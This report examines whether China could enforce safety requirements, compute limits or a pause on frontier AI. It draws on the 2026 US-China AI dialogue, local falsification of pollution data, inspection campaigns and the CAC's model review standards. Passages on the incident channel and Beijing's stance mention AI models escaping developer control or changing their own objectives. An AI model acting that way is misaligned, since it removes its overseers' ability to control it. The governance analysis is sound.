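# Could China Enforce Limits on Its Own Frontier AI?

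## What enforcement would require, and what Beijing has agreed to so far

Nearly all of the world's most capable AI models come from developers in the United States and China. During 2026, the heads of several American AI companies began to call for slower development because they thought the technology was advancing faster than the means of making it safe. All their proposals face the difficulty that a slowdown in one country does little good if the other carries on. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic and the most prominent advocate of a slowdown, has called this the "toughest dilemma" in his own plan. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reports his remark.

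An agreement between the two governments would be worth having only if each could hold its own companies to it. In China, local officials and companies have carried out some of Beijing's orders to the letter within weeks, but have ignored or quietly bent many others. It is far from obvious which they would do with limits on AI, although many people assume that China could enforce them easily because the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs, taken together) faces no competitive elections or independent courts.

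State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which is separate from its willingness to make them. In the 1980s, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished despotic power, the range of things rulers can decide without bargaining with anyone, from infrastructural power, their ability to put those decisions into effect across the country. China's leaders have a great deal of despotic power, but it is unclear how much infrastructural power they have over AI laboratories, chips and data centres.

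Capacity and willingness to enforce a limit are easy to confuse. The fact that Chinese companies are training ever larger models doesn't show that Beijing cannot control them, because a government with perfect control and no wish to slow down would let them do the same. A leader can also sincerely promise a limit that the bureaucracy then fails to enforce. The two also affect each other. A government that doubts its control over its own provinces has reason not to sign an agreement, because it would take the blame for violations it could not prevent. A government that badly wants something can often build the capacity for it, given time.

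### Chips, training runs and open weights

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. It consists of a very long list of numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters. Developers start with random numbers and use computers to adjust them on trillions of words of text and code until the model predicts well. This whole process is called a training run.

Compute is the computing power that this takes. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

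total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens of training data

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is there because the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

By the rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and developers usually get about 40% of that. So 10,000 of them would need around 35 days for this run and would draw about ten megawatts throughout.

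That is a large, hot, power-hungry object for a government to look for, but the weights of the same model would take up only about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Many Chinese developers also release open weights, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts who put two such releases from the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, close to the US frontier. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a government has its best chance of controlling a model before and during training, provided the training happens on its own soil. Chinese developers also train offshore, on chips they own or rent outside mainland China. Washington moved to restrict those rentals in mid-November 2026, AsiaOne reported.

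### Three kinds of commitment

The least restrictive commitment Beijing could make is to a safety requirement, a rule on how developers must test, secure or run a model that still leaves them free to keep building. For example, the government could require every developer to test whether a new model can help carry out cyberattacks, and to file the results with a regulator before release. Some companies have already set themselves similar rules in a written frontier safety policy, which commits them to test for dangerous capabilities and take set precautions if they find any. Meeting such a requirement would take a company some weeks and some money, so few would risk defying the state over it. Companies are more likely to comply only on paper, by running tests too weak to find anything.

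A compute limit is a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use for one training run or hold in total. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP per run, the model in the example above would use about an eighth of it. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but crossing it only triggers extra duties. To enforce a cap, officials would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, and notice when a company splits one big run into several that look small. As training methods improve, developers get a better model out of the same compute, so a fixed ceiling restrains them less each year.

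A development pause is a halt to training models above a stated level, either for a set time or until some condition is met. One company's delay is a small example. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to tighten security around its weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. A national pause would require an order to every developer in China to stop training models above the stated level for, say, six months. All of them would have to comply, including any working for the military, while their engineers sat idle and each developer was unsure whether the others had stopped.

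There is no settled definition of what enforcers would be stopping. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists several possible meanings of "paced" development: a capability threshold, a rule on how companies allocate computing power, or a balance between running current models and developing new ones. Inspectors would need to look for something different in each case.

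The ranking from requirement to limit to pause is rough, because a six-week pause is probably easier to enforce than a ten-year compute ceiling.

### Who would have to act

The decision would rest with the Party's top leaders, Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee. Party commissions for cyberspace and for science and technology coordinate the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that AI companies deal with most, polices online content and runs the registration system, which requires companies to file a model with the authorities, and sometimes to pass a review, before releasing it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, has a say over large investments, energy and the siting of data centres. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and the chip industry, the Ministry of Science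 and Technology oversees research, and the Ministry of Commerce oversees trade and export controls.

Provincial and city governments do most of the work of governing. They supply AI companies with land, electricity and subsidies, and they would send the staff to inspect data centres. Beijing checks on them partly through central inspection, in which teams from the capital visit and can have local officials punished. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is outside this system and answers to the Party through the Central Military Commission.

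The limits would apply to AI developers. Most of the leading ones are private companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and a few others. State-backed institutes such as the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen work alongside them.

The Cyberspace Administration could run a testing requirement more or less alone, by extending what it already does. A compute limit would also need the planners, the industry ministry and the local governments that host the data centres. A full pause would need all of these and the PLA, so an order to pause could fail in more places.

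### Five features for comparing precedents

China has never tried to enforce a ceiling or a pause on frontier AI, so the evidence on whether it could has to come from other things the party-state has tried to control, such as bitcoin mining and the spread of COVID-19. None of these is a close match for AI, and how useful each one is as a comparison depends largely on five features.

1. How many targets there are. Officials can summon the heads of ten companies to a meeting room. They cannot do that with a million households.
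2. How visible the targets are to Beijing. Some activities show up on an electricity meter, and others need only a laptop and a rented room. What counts is what the central government can see for itself, without relying on reports from local officials who may prefer it not to know.
3. What local officials gain from evasion. If the forbidden activity brings a city tax revenue, jobs and the growth figures on which careers depend, its officials have good reason to look away. If it brings them only trouble, they may enforce the ban harder than anyone asked.
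4. How high the leadership ranks the goal. Chinese officials receive more orders than they can carry out, and they sort them by what their superiors will punish.
5. How long compliance must last. The party-state often works by campaign enforcement, short and intense enforcement ordered from above in place of steady routine supervision. This can produce startling results in a month. Whether they survive the end of the campaign is another matter.

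The fourth feature, how much the leadership cared about the goal, matters because results depend on willingness as well as capacity. A case where the leadership cared about nothing else shows roughly the most the system can do. If it cared only a little, a failure reflects its priorities more than its abilities and should not be counted as proof of weak capacity.

The features also vary by type of commitment. A limit on frontier training would apply to only a few companies, because few in China can train a frontier model, while a rule on how people use open weights after release would apply to an enormous number of people.

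### What the two governments have agreed

Nothing Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 commits China to any of the three. At their meeting in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

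Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American text is nearly identical, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that it uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", and a slightly looser deadline, "by November 2026". Neither text includes an agreement to slow AI development. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts it spoke to thought the working-level contacts were important.

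The incident channel is largely undefined so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Two months later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

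Even so, the channel would be a modest test of state capacity. Before Beijing can warn Washington that a model has escaped its developer's control, someone at the Chinese company has to tell Beijing. So the channel would work only if Chinese companies had a duty to report incidents to the government and obeyed it. Some people on the Chinese side seem to recognize this. The state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November US–China AI dialogue will discuss"), reported from people close to the Chinese negotiators that time had run short in September and that both sides had left the specifics for November. It proposed a shared grading of AI risks and firm terms for which incidents must be reported, how fast, with what information, and with what consequences for failing to report.

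The other likely item for November was testing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Gilad Abiri argued for going further in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"). An incident channel works only after something has gone wrong, Abiri wrote, so the natural next subject is the safety requirements developers must meet before they release a powerful system.

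It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, five days after Trump and Xi met again, this time in Shenzhen, Caixin still listed it as due that month. Xinhua's report on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention a session of the dialogue. The two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the round, or the round may have been delayed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

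Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed on AI in Shenzhen differ. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI must not launch major military actions without a human involved, AsiaOne reported. Xinhua's report includes only the general line about human control, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails". That claim deserves little weight for now because, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

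### Beijing's view of a slowdown

Beijing has publicly rejected a slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow itself down. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Asked about the slowdown debate, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

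The Chinese complaint has some merit. In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. To Beijing, this looked like a request to stop advancing while the United States extended its lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom Stan quotes, said Amodei wants China's cooperation eventually but wants to hold China back in the meantime. American politicians are just as suspicious. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium because it would give China the advantage.

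A cruder version of the argument, that no American company would slow down, now looks wrong. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, made it to Qi in September: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." By 30 November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that they had slowed some of their own work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had done so "at a real competitive cost".

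Those disclosures did not change minds at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Faisal summarises the South China Morning Post's report of the discussion, published the next day. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than a handful of company chiefs. Both are advisers rather than members of the government, but they are senior.

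They did not reject limits altogether. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design parameters or change their own objectives, which is close to what worries Amodei. Gong proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and freedom to innovate. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the panel, warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set.

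Xi has also spoken in favor of controls more consistently than Trump. EconoTimes noted that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July. At the White House in September, Xi pressed for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, a contrast The Business Times put in the headline of *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed any global regulation that might stifle AI. These speeches are weak evidence of what China would sign, because Xi risks little by asking for safeguards that Trump is going to refuse.

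These statements show Beijing fairly open to safety requirements and opposed to a pause. Compute limits have been discussed much less, and Beijing would probably resist them while American export controls already limit how many chips China can buy. A common ceiling might barely constrain Chinese companies today, but it would look like a promise never to catch up. Scott Singer, in the exchange with Leicht, attributes the September rejection to geopolitics and thinks Beijing's position may well change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That change could happen quickly, but chip inventories, trained inspectors and reporting duties take longer to put in place, so a leadership that changed its mind in a crisis would have to work with whatever it had already built.

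## How orders from Beijing are carried out or evaded by local governments

Beijing would have to rely at least partly on provinces, cities and counties to enforce limits on AI. The best evidence on how well local governments carry out its orders comes from air pollution. Beijing gave local officials numerical targets for cleaner air, but the officials often gained more from keeping factories running. Economists have since checked the officials' reports against data from satellites and automatic instruments.

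### From a national target to a city's score

An order of this kind usually starts as a numerical target in a plan. In its five-year plan for 2006–2010, the central government promised to cut emissions of sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas that comes mainly from burning coal, by 10% from their 2005 level. It then gave each province its own target, and *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution* (2018) notes that the targets varied widely. Provinces divided their targets among cities, which divided theirs among counties and factories.

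Orders from Beijing are hard to carry out partly because ministries set targets with little idea of what each place can manage. Zhou (2010), in *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China*, quotes a city official who said that superiors would ask their staff to "take down the moon for them in three days".

Beijing then ties the target to careers. From 1989 it ranked major cities every year on their environmental record, with 20 points for air quality. What counted was the number of "blue-sky days", on which an official pollution index stayed within 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the scoring rule for 2006–2010:

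points = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

A city's score depended on the share of blue-sky days in the year. It got no points at 30% and the full 20 at 85%, so each extra blue-sky day between those levels was worth about a tenth of a point. A city with 300 blue-sky days scored 19 and needed eleven more for full marks. A mayor competing for promotion could get them by closing factories, or by changing the readings on eleven days that had narrowly missed the standard.

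The second way was easy because the cities measured their own air and sent the results up. Beijing had few ways to check the figures other than sending people to look.

### Bargaining at the top, collusion further down

Political scientists call the wider system "fragmented authoritarianism", a term Brødsgaard traces to a 1988 study by Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg. Nobody outside the Party can challenge its rule, but authority inside the state is split among ministries and territories that have to bargain with each other. A ministry and a province hold the same rank, for example, so neither can give the other a binding order. If they disagree, the dispute goes up to a leader who has time for only a few. In *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, Mertha (2009) argued that these rules still held but that more players had joined the bargaining, among them journalists, campaign groups and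 officials from once-marginal agencies.

Xi has since concentrated a good deal of power in Party commissions. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), from the Japan Forum on International Relations, examined how far policy-making had moved away from the fragmented authoritarianism model and noted that some scholars wanted to replace it. The model probably fits worst when Xi personally backs an order. He can't do that for many orders at once, and a rule that mattered only to the Cyberspace Administration or only to the planning agency would still face the problems the model describes.

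County officials who find a violation in a township have a strong reason to help hide it, according to Zhou, a sociologist at Stanford. Beijing cannot watch every township, so it relies on counties to do so. But under a rule of joint responsibility, it also punishes the county when something goes badly wrong in a township. The reason to hide violations is even stronger for the goals Beijing cares about most, because under a "one-item veto" a single failure cancels everything else the local government has achieved that year.

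A township official described to Zhou how local officials evaded inspections under the birth limits. When a provincial team set out on an unannounced inspection, city and county offices phoned ahead with its route and licence plate. Village officials watched the roads from early morning, and when the team came into view, families moved any babies born outside the rules out of the village. In another case, national safety inspectors ordered a township to close its illegal coal mines. The township closed the mines but reopened them the day after the inspectors left.

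A local government can evade an order while still enforcing it. One township had two permanent staff to enforce the birth limits and about twenty temporary staff paid from the fines. Full compliance would have left no money to pay the temporary staff, so the township made sure to find two or three violations a year.

Zhou argues that when a target is unrealistic or hard to measure, heavier penalties lead to more collusion, because officials have more to lose and still no honest way to succeed. This matters for the incident channel that Beijing and Washington are setting up. If a city's leaders lose their jobs whenever a local laboratory reports that it has lost control of a model, they will want the laboratory to keep quiet.

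This account may apply less well to AI laboratories today. Zhou worked mostly in counties and townships, many of them short of money, and wrote before Xi's anti-corruption campaign made this kind of mutual protection riskier. Zhou expects more collusion where the chain of command is longer, and less where officials have enough money to carry out their orders. AI laboratories tend to be in rich cities near the top of that chain.

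### False readings

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily pollution readings from 113 cities for 2001–2010 and looked for signs of cheating around the cut-off for a blue-sky day. Real pollution varies smoothly, so days just over the cut-off should be about as common as days just under it. If officials lower readings that are slightly over the cut-off, there will be too few days just above it and too many just below.

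In about half of the cities, the readings for PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, showed a sudden break of this kind. The readings for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue, showed no such break. The suspicious readings tended to fall on clear, still days, when a good score would have looked believable. Closing factories for a day can also bring a city under the threshold, but the two economists argue that this would not leave so sharp a break, because nobody can control air pollution that precisely. They call their evidence suggestive. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a similar break in 37 large cities.

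Cheating around the pollution cutoff for a "blue-sky day" seems to have been fairly modest. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) estimated that Beijing's city officials had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of the blue-sky days they reported each year. But the method only detects cheating that leaves a break in the data at the cutoff, so it would miss a city that lowered every reading by a third.

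Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, estimated how much local governments had under-reported air pollution. As part of its "war on pollution", the central government automated the monitoring stations, which took the readings out of local hands. The economists compared the figures just before and just after the switch at 654 stations. Installing a new instrument doesn't make the air dirtier, so any jump shows roughly how much the old figures had left out. Reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed up. Some of the jump may reflect small differences between the old and new instruments. But in their earlier working paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer and dirtier cities, which looks more like deliberate misreporting than a difference in instruments.

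*Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) found that reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the 123 cities, though the rise was statistically significant in only 33.

So Beijing can fix false reporting by taking over the instruments, but a study of coal power plants shows that it matters a great deal whose premises they stand on. From 1 July 2014, existing plants had to meet tighter limits on sulphur dioxide. In most of the country the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. In "key regions", mainly around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, it fell to 50. Automatic monitors in the plants' chimneys uploaded hourly readings to a public website.

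Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected these readings from 256 plants in four provinces and compared those from 35 relatively isolated plants with NASA satellite measurements of the air around them.

| Fall in sulphur dioxide after the deadline | Chimney monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regions (limit of 200) | 32.5% | 20.8% |
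| Key regions (limit of 50) | 51% | about zero |

The study's 51% fall is measured in log points, which overstate large falls when read as percentages. The actual fall is about 40%. Even so, the plants under the toughest rule reported the biggest improvement, and the satellite detected none. The sample is small, at 35 plants. Not every plant can have faked its data, because monitors in key regions showed violations about half the time after the deadline. Karplus and colleagues treat the mismatch as a reason to examine the data more closely.

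An AI company that runs its own safety tests and keeps its own training logs is in the same position as the power plant. Its figures will probably be roughly right if the rule is mild, but Beijing would need to take its own measurements if the rule is severe enough to stop a release.

### A month of inspectors

Central inspections of pollution control began in December 2015 and covered all 31 provincial-level regions of the mainland over the next two years. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) describes the procedure. Beijing picked a new team for each round, mostly from the environment ministry and the Party's General Office, and gave the province at most six weeks' notice. The team stayed for about a month, made unannounced visits to factories and opened hotlines for complaints. Afterwards, each city had 30 days to submit a plan for fixing the problems the team had found.

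The inspectors investigated more than 135,000 complaints, punished over 29,000 companies, held almost 18,000 officials accountable and had 1,527 people detained.

Karplus and Wu used sulphur dioxide readings from the public air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants to compare cities under inspection with similar cities that had not yet been inspected. Sulphur dioxide levels fell by 25–27% while the inspectors were present, then returned to their previous level within two to three months of the inspectors' departure.

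Pollution returned fastest at plants that answered to the central government, probably because a city's environment bureau has little power over a company that outranks it. Karplus and Wu were more puzzled that Beijing let this happen when it could have watched the pollution return through its own automatic monitoring network. Better data had solved the reporting problem but had not given anyone a lasting reason to act on it.

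Other researchers disagree about how long the effect lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round of inspections had a lasting effect on air quality, mainly on PM10 and sulphur dioxide. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found limited effects and no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. The study by Karplus and Wu deserves the most weight because it looks at individual plants. However, its data stop in May 2018, and Beijing had by then announced that the inspections would return every few years. Officials may behave better when they expect another inspection.

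### Why Beijing closes clean factories along with dirty ones

Beijing sometimes gives up on careful regulation and has whole districts shut down. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong province, after inspectors found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later, according to Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop operating. At midnight officials cut the power to an entire industrial park, including factories in the middle of production and companies that regulators had certified as compliant. They told another 412 factories to reduce output.

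The bans lasted for months, until a looming debt crisis forced the city to lift them. A senior local official estimated that they had eliminated 60,000 jobs and led companies to default on 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) of loans. Fine-particle pollution did fall by 25% between January and May.

Linyi was an extreme case of a common practice. Between 2010 and 2015, local governments forced thousands of factories to halt or cut production in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities, the tier just below the province. Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation" and thinks it is a symptom of state weakness, although it looks like strength. Beijing cannot easily tell whether a city's inspectors are policing hundreds of different factories honestly, but it can easily tell whether the factories are shut. A blanket order also leaves local officials no discretion to abuse. In a chapter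 titled *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023), van der Kamp argues that the closures are meant to frighten bureaucrats more than polluters.

A simpler explanation is that poor cities lack the staff to regulate properly, and closing a factory is cheap to enforce. In an interview with Goron (2023), also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*, van der Kamp accepts part of this. One local official had pointed out that closing everyone has another advantage, because nobody then asks which inspector took bribes. But the closures in van der Kamp's data came from lists that central ministries had drawn up, and cities would be unlikely to volunteer for losses on that scale. Both explanations may well be true. Each suggests that a government with few people able to judge what is happening inside an AI laboratory would be drawn to the simplest possible order.

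Blunt force weakens companies' incentive to comply with a long-term rule. Companies that had paid for cleaner equipment were shut down along with the rest, so others had less reason to buy it. After one crackdown on waste recycling, the owner of a surviving factory refused to move to the new "clean" industrial park because he did not trust the government to spare him there either. Van der Kamp notes that output tends to recover and then surge months after a campaign.

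### Steel, coal and the price wars

Heavy industry is a closer test case for a compute limit, because Beijing was trying to cut capacity rather than emissions. In February 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans to remove 100–150 million tonnes of steelmaking capacity within five years and about 500 million tonnes of coal capacity in three to five years. Provinces took on shares of the total and, by the official count, beat their targets, cutting 65 million tonnes of steel capacity in 2016 against a goal of 45 million.

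China's steel output rose slightly in 2016 even though provinces closed steel capacity that year. Unused capacity was the easiest to close, and a 2017 analysis for Greenpeace East Asia estimated that nearly three quarters of the capacity closed in 2016 had already been idle. If Beijing ordered provinces to retire a given number of AI chips, they would presumably start with idle ones.

Beijing had more success against induction-furnace steel. Small mills melted scrap in electric furnaces, where they could not properly control the metal's quality, and sold the steel cheaply to builders. Beijing had outlawed the practice years before, but local governments tolerated the mills, and the illegal steel did not appear in official statistics. In late 2016 the State Council investigated one such mill in Jiangsu province and a company in Hebei that had built new capacity without permission. More than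 a hundred people faced punishment. The State Council then ordered all such furnaces in the country shut by the end of June 2017.

By the government's count, the closures removed around 140 million tonnes of capacity. Official steel output still rose to a record in 2017, mostly because legal mills took over the customers and their output was included in the official figures, while the illegal steel had not been. The order was simple, since every furnace of this type was illegal and an inspector could recognise one on sight. It also had powerful support from the large mills, which gained from it.

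China's leadership had the capacity to enforce a limit on coal production in 2016 but was unwilling to accept the consequences. From that spring, Beijing told mines to plan for 276 working days a year instead of 330. Production dropped, and prices climbed so fast that the planning agency was relaxing the rule by the autumn.

The current campaign is harder. Since 2025 Beijing has been trying to stop what it calls "involution", competition so fierce that whole industries sell at a loss, mainly in electric cars, solar panels and batteries. In July 2025 Xi called for an end to disorderly price-cutting and for outdated capacity to close. Carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, a revised competition law barred online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, and the government ended export tax rebates for solar panels from April 2026. Producers of polysilicon, the raw material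 for solar panels, set up a joint company in December 2025 to deal with surplus plants. Weeks later the market regulator warned them against fixing output and prices.

By early 2026 the results were patchy. Polysilicon prices had recovered from their lows, but carmakers kept finding new ways to offer discounts. These factories are modern and legal, so Beijing has no equivalent of the induction furnace to ban. Local governments helped build them, and each wants the closures to happen in another province. In July 2025 Xi himself criticized the duplication, asking officials whether every province had to develop the same few industries, such as AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

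### What cities have at stake in AI

Local governments want AI companies for much the same reasons they once wanted steelworks. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found that cities and provinces carry out national AI policy mainly by giving subsidies, tax breaks and grants. They rarely impose restrictions. Many have built technology parks for AI companies, and some offer companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing power.

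Some local governments are also shareholders in AI companies. Cheng and Lim found that the state typically holds a minority stake and leaves daily management to others, often the founders. In March 2025, investment funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A city that enforced a limit on training would lower the value of its own investment.

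Local officials would, however, find it very hard to hide a developer like Alibaba. The central government required 14,410 firms to upload their pollution readings, but it would have perhaps ten frontier developers to watch. Most are headquartered in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The Party chiefs of Beijing and Shanghai sit on the Politburo, so the chain of command there is about as short as any in China.

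The sulphur targets show that orders are easier to enforce when they fall on a few large, similar companies. Power companies delivered most of the reduction, and five state-owned groups owned most of their plants. *Air Pollution Control Policies in China* describes how the large plants quickly installed scrubbers, which strip sulphur from chimney gas, once the government paid 0.015 yuan more per kilowatt-hour for electricity from plants that had them. The plants began running the scrubbers properly later, as the government tightened its policy. AI companies might respond to a safety requirement in the same way, hiring the staff and buying the tools well before they let the results delay a product.

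Frontier AI companies are few and famous, which would also make it harder for local governments to discipline them. Centrally owned power plants were the first to resume polluting because no city could discipline them, and a district official sent to inspect a national champion would be in the same weak position. Beijing would have to keep sending its own inspectors.

### Requirements, compute limits and pauses

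For a safety requirement, the small number of developers matters far more than the interests of their host cities. Testing a model before release costs a city almost nothing, so its officials have little reason to interfere, and the national regulator can deal with each company directly. The weak point is that the figures come from the companies themselves. If a model may be sold only when it scores below a set limit on a test of dangerous skills, its developer will be tempted to understate the score, as mayors were tempted to understate air pollution when the index was near 100.

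Local interests probably matter more for a compute limit. Data centres are spread over many provinces, including poor ones such as Guizhou and Gansu that are relying on them for growth. Local governments helped to pay for many of them and need tenants. A ceiling on how many chips each developer may hold would depend on inventories, and if local officials compiled those, they would probably be about as unreliable as the old air pollution readings. Beijing could instead take readings directly from the data centres, as it did for air pollution, but someone would still have to act on them month after month. A ceiling on the compute used in a single training run would be easier to enforce, because only the big developers could exceed it.

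Beijing could probably impose a pause quickly because it is the bluntest kind of limit. An order such as "No large training runs until further notice" leaves local officials nothing to interpret, and only a handful of companies would have to obey it. For a halt of a few months, the small number of companies would matter more to enforcement than whatever their cities stood to lose.

Over several years, local governments would become more likely to evade the limits. Data centres would lose tenants while their loans still fell due, and debt ended the ban in Linyi. Local officials would also have to guess what the leadership really wanted. Van der Kamp told Goron that control tends to be short-lived when it depends on local officials sharing their leaders' aims, and that it weakens when they think those aims have changed. Officials had little doubt about steel furnaces, because nobody in Beijing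 wanted more of them. But officials who had spent a decade hearing that AI was the future would find it easy to believe that a pause was temporary and to keep their laboratories ready to restart.

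## The rules China already enforces on AI models

Before a company offers a new chatbot to the Chinese public, it must submit the model for review by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC has cleared more than a thousand services. The review is the closest thing China has to a safety requirement for frontier models, although its main purpose is to keep forbidden content out of their answers.

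Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, begins its April 2026 overview of the AI rules with a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. A regulation on deepfakes and other synthetic media followed in January 2023. The most important rule for large models is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

### From training data to launch

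Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot based on the model from the earlier example, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, English text in AGORA) requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which would include any popular chatbot. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment before serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

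A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the details of the assessment. It took effect in November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory. But officials use it to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would presumably struggle to get its model approved.

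The checks start with the training data. Before collecting text from a website, the company must examine a sample, and if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not use that source. It samples the text again after collecting it, then filters all of it. An assessor later reads at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean, and runs software over at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean. For the Hangzhou company, 10% would be about 2 trillion tokens.

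The testers then check the model itself. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers, covering 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
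| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Badly wrong medical or financial answers |

The testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks.

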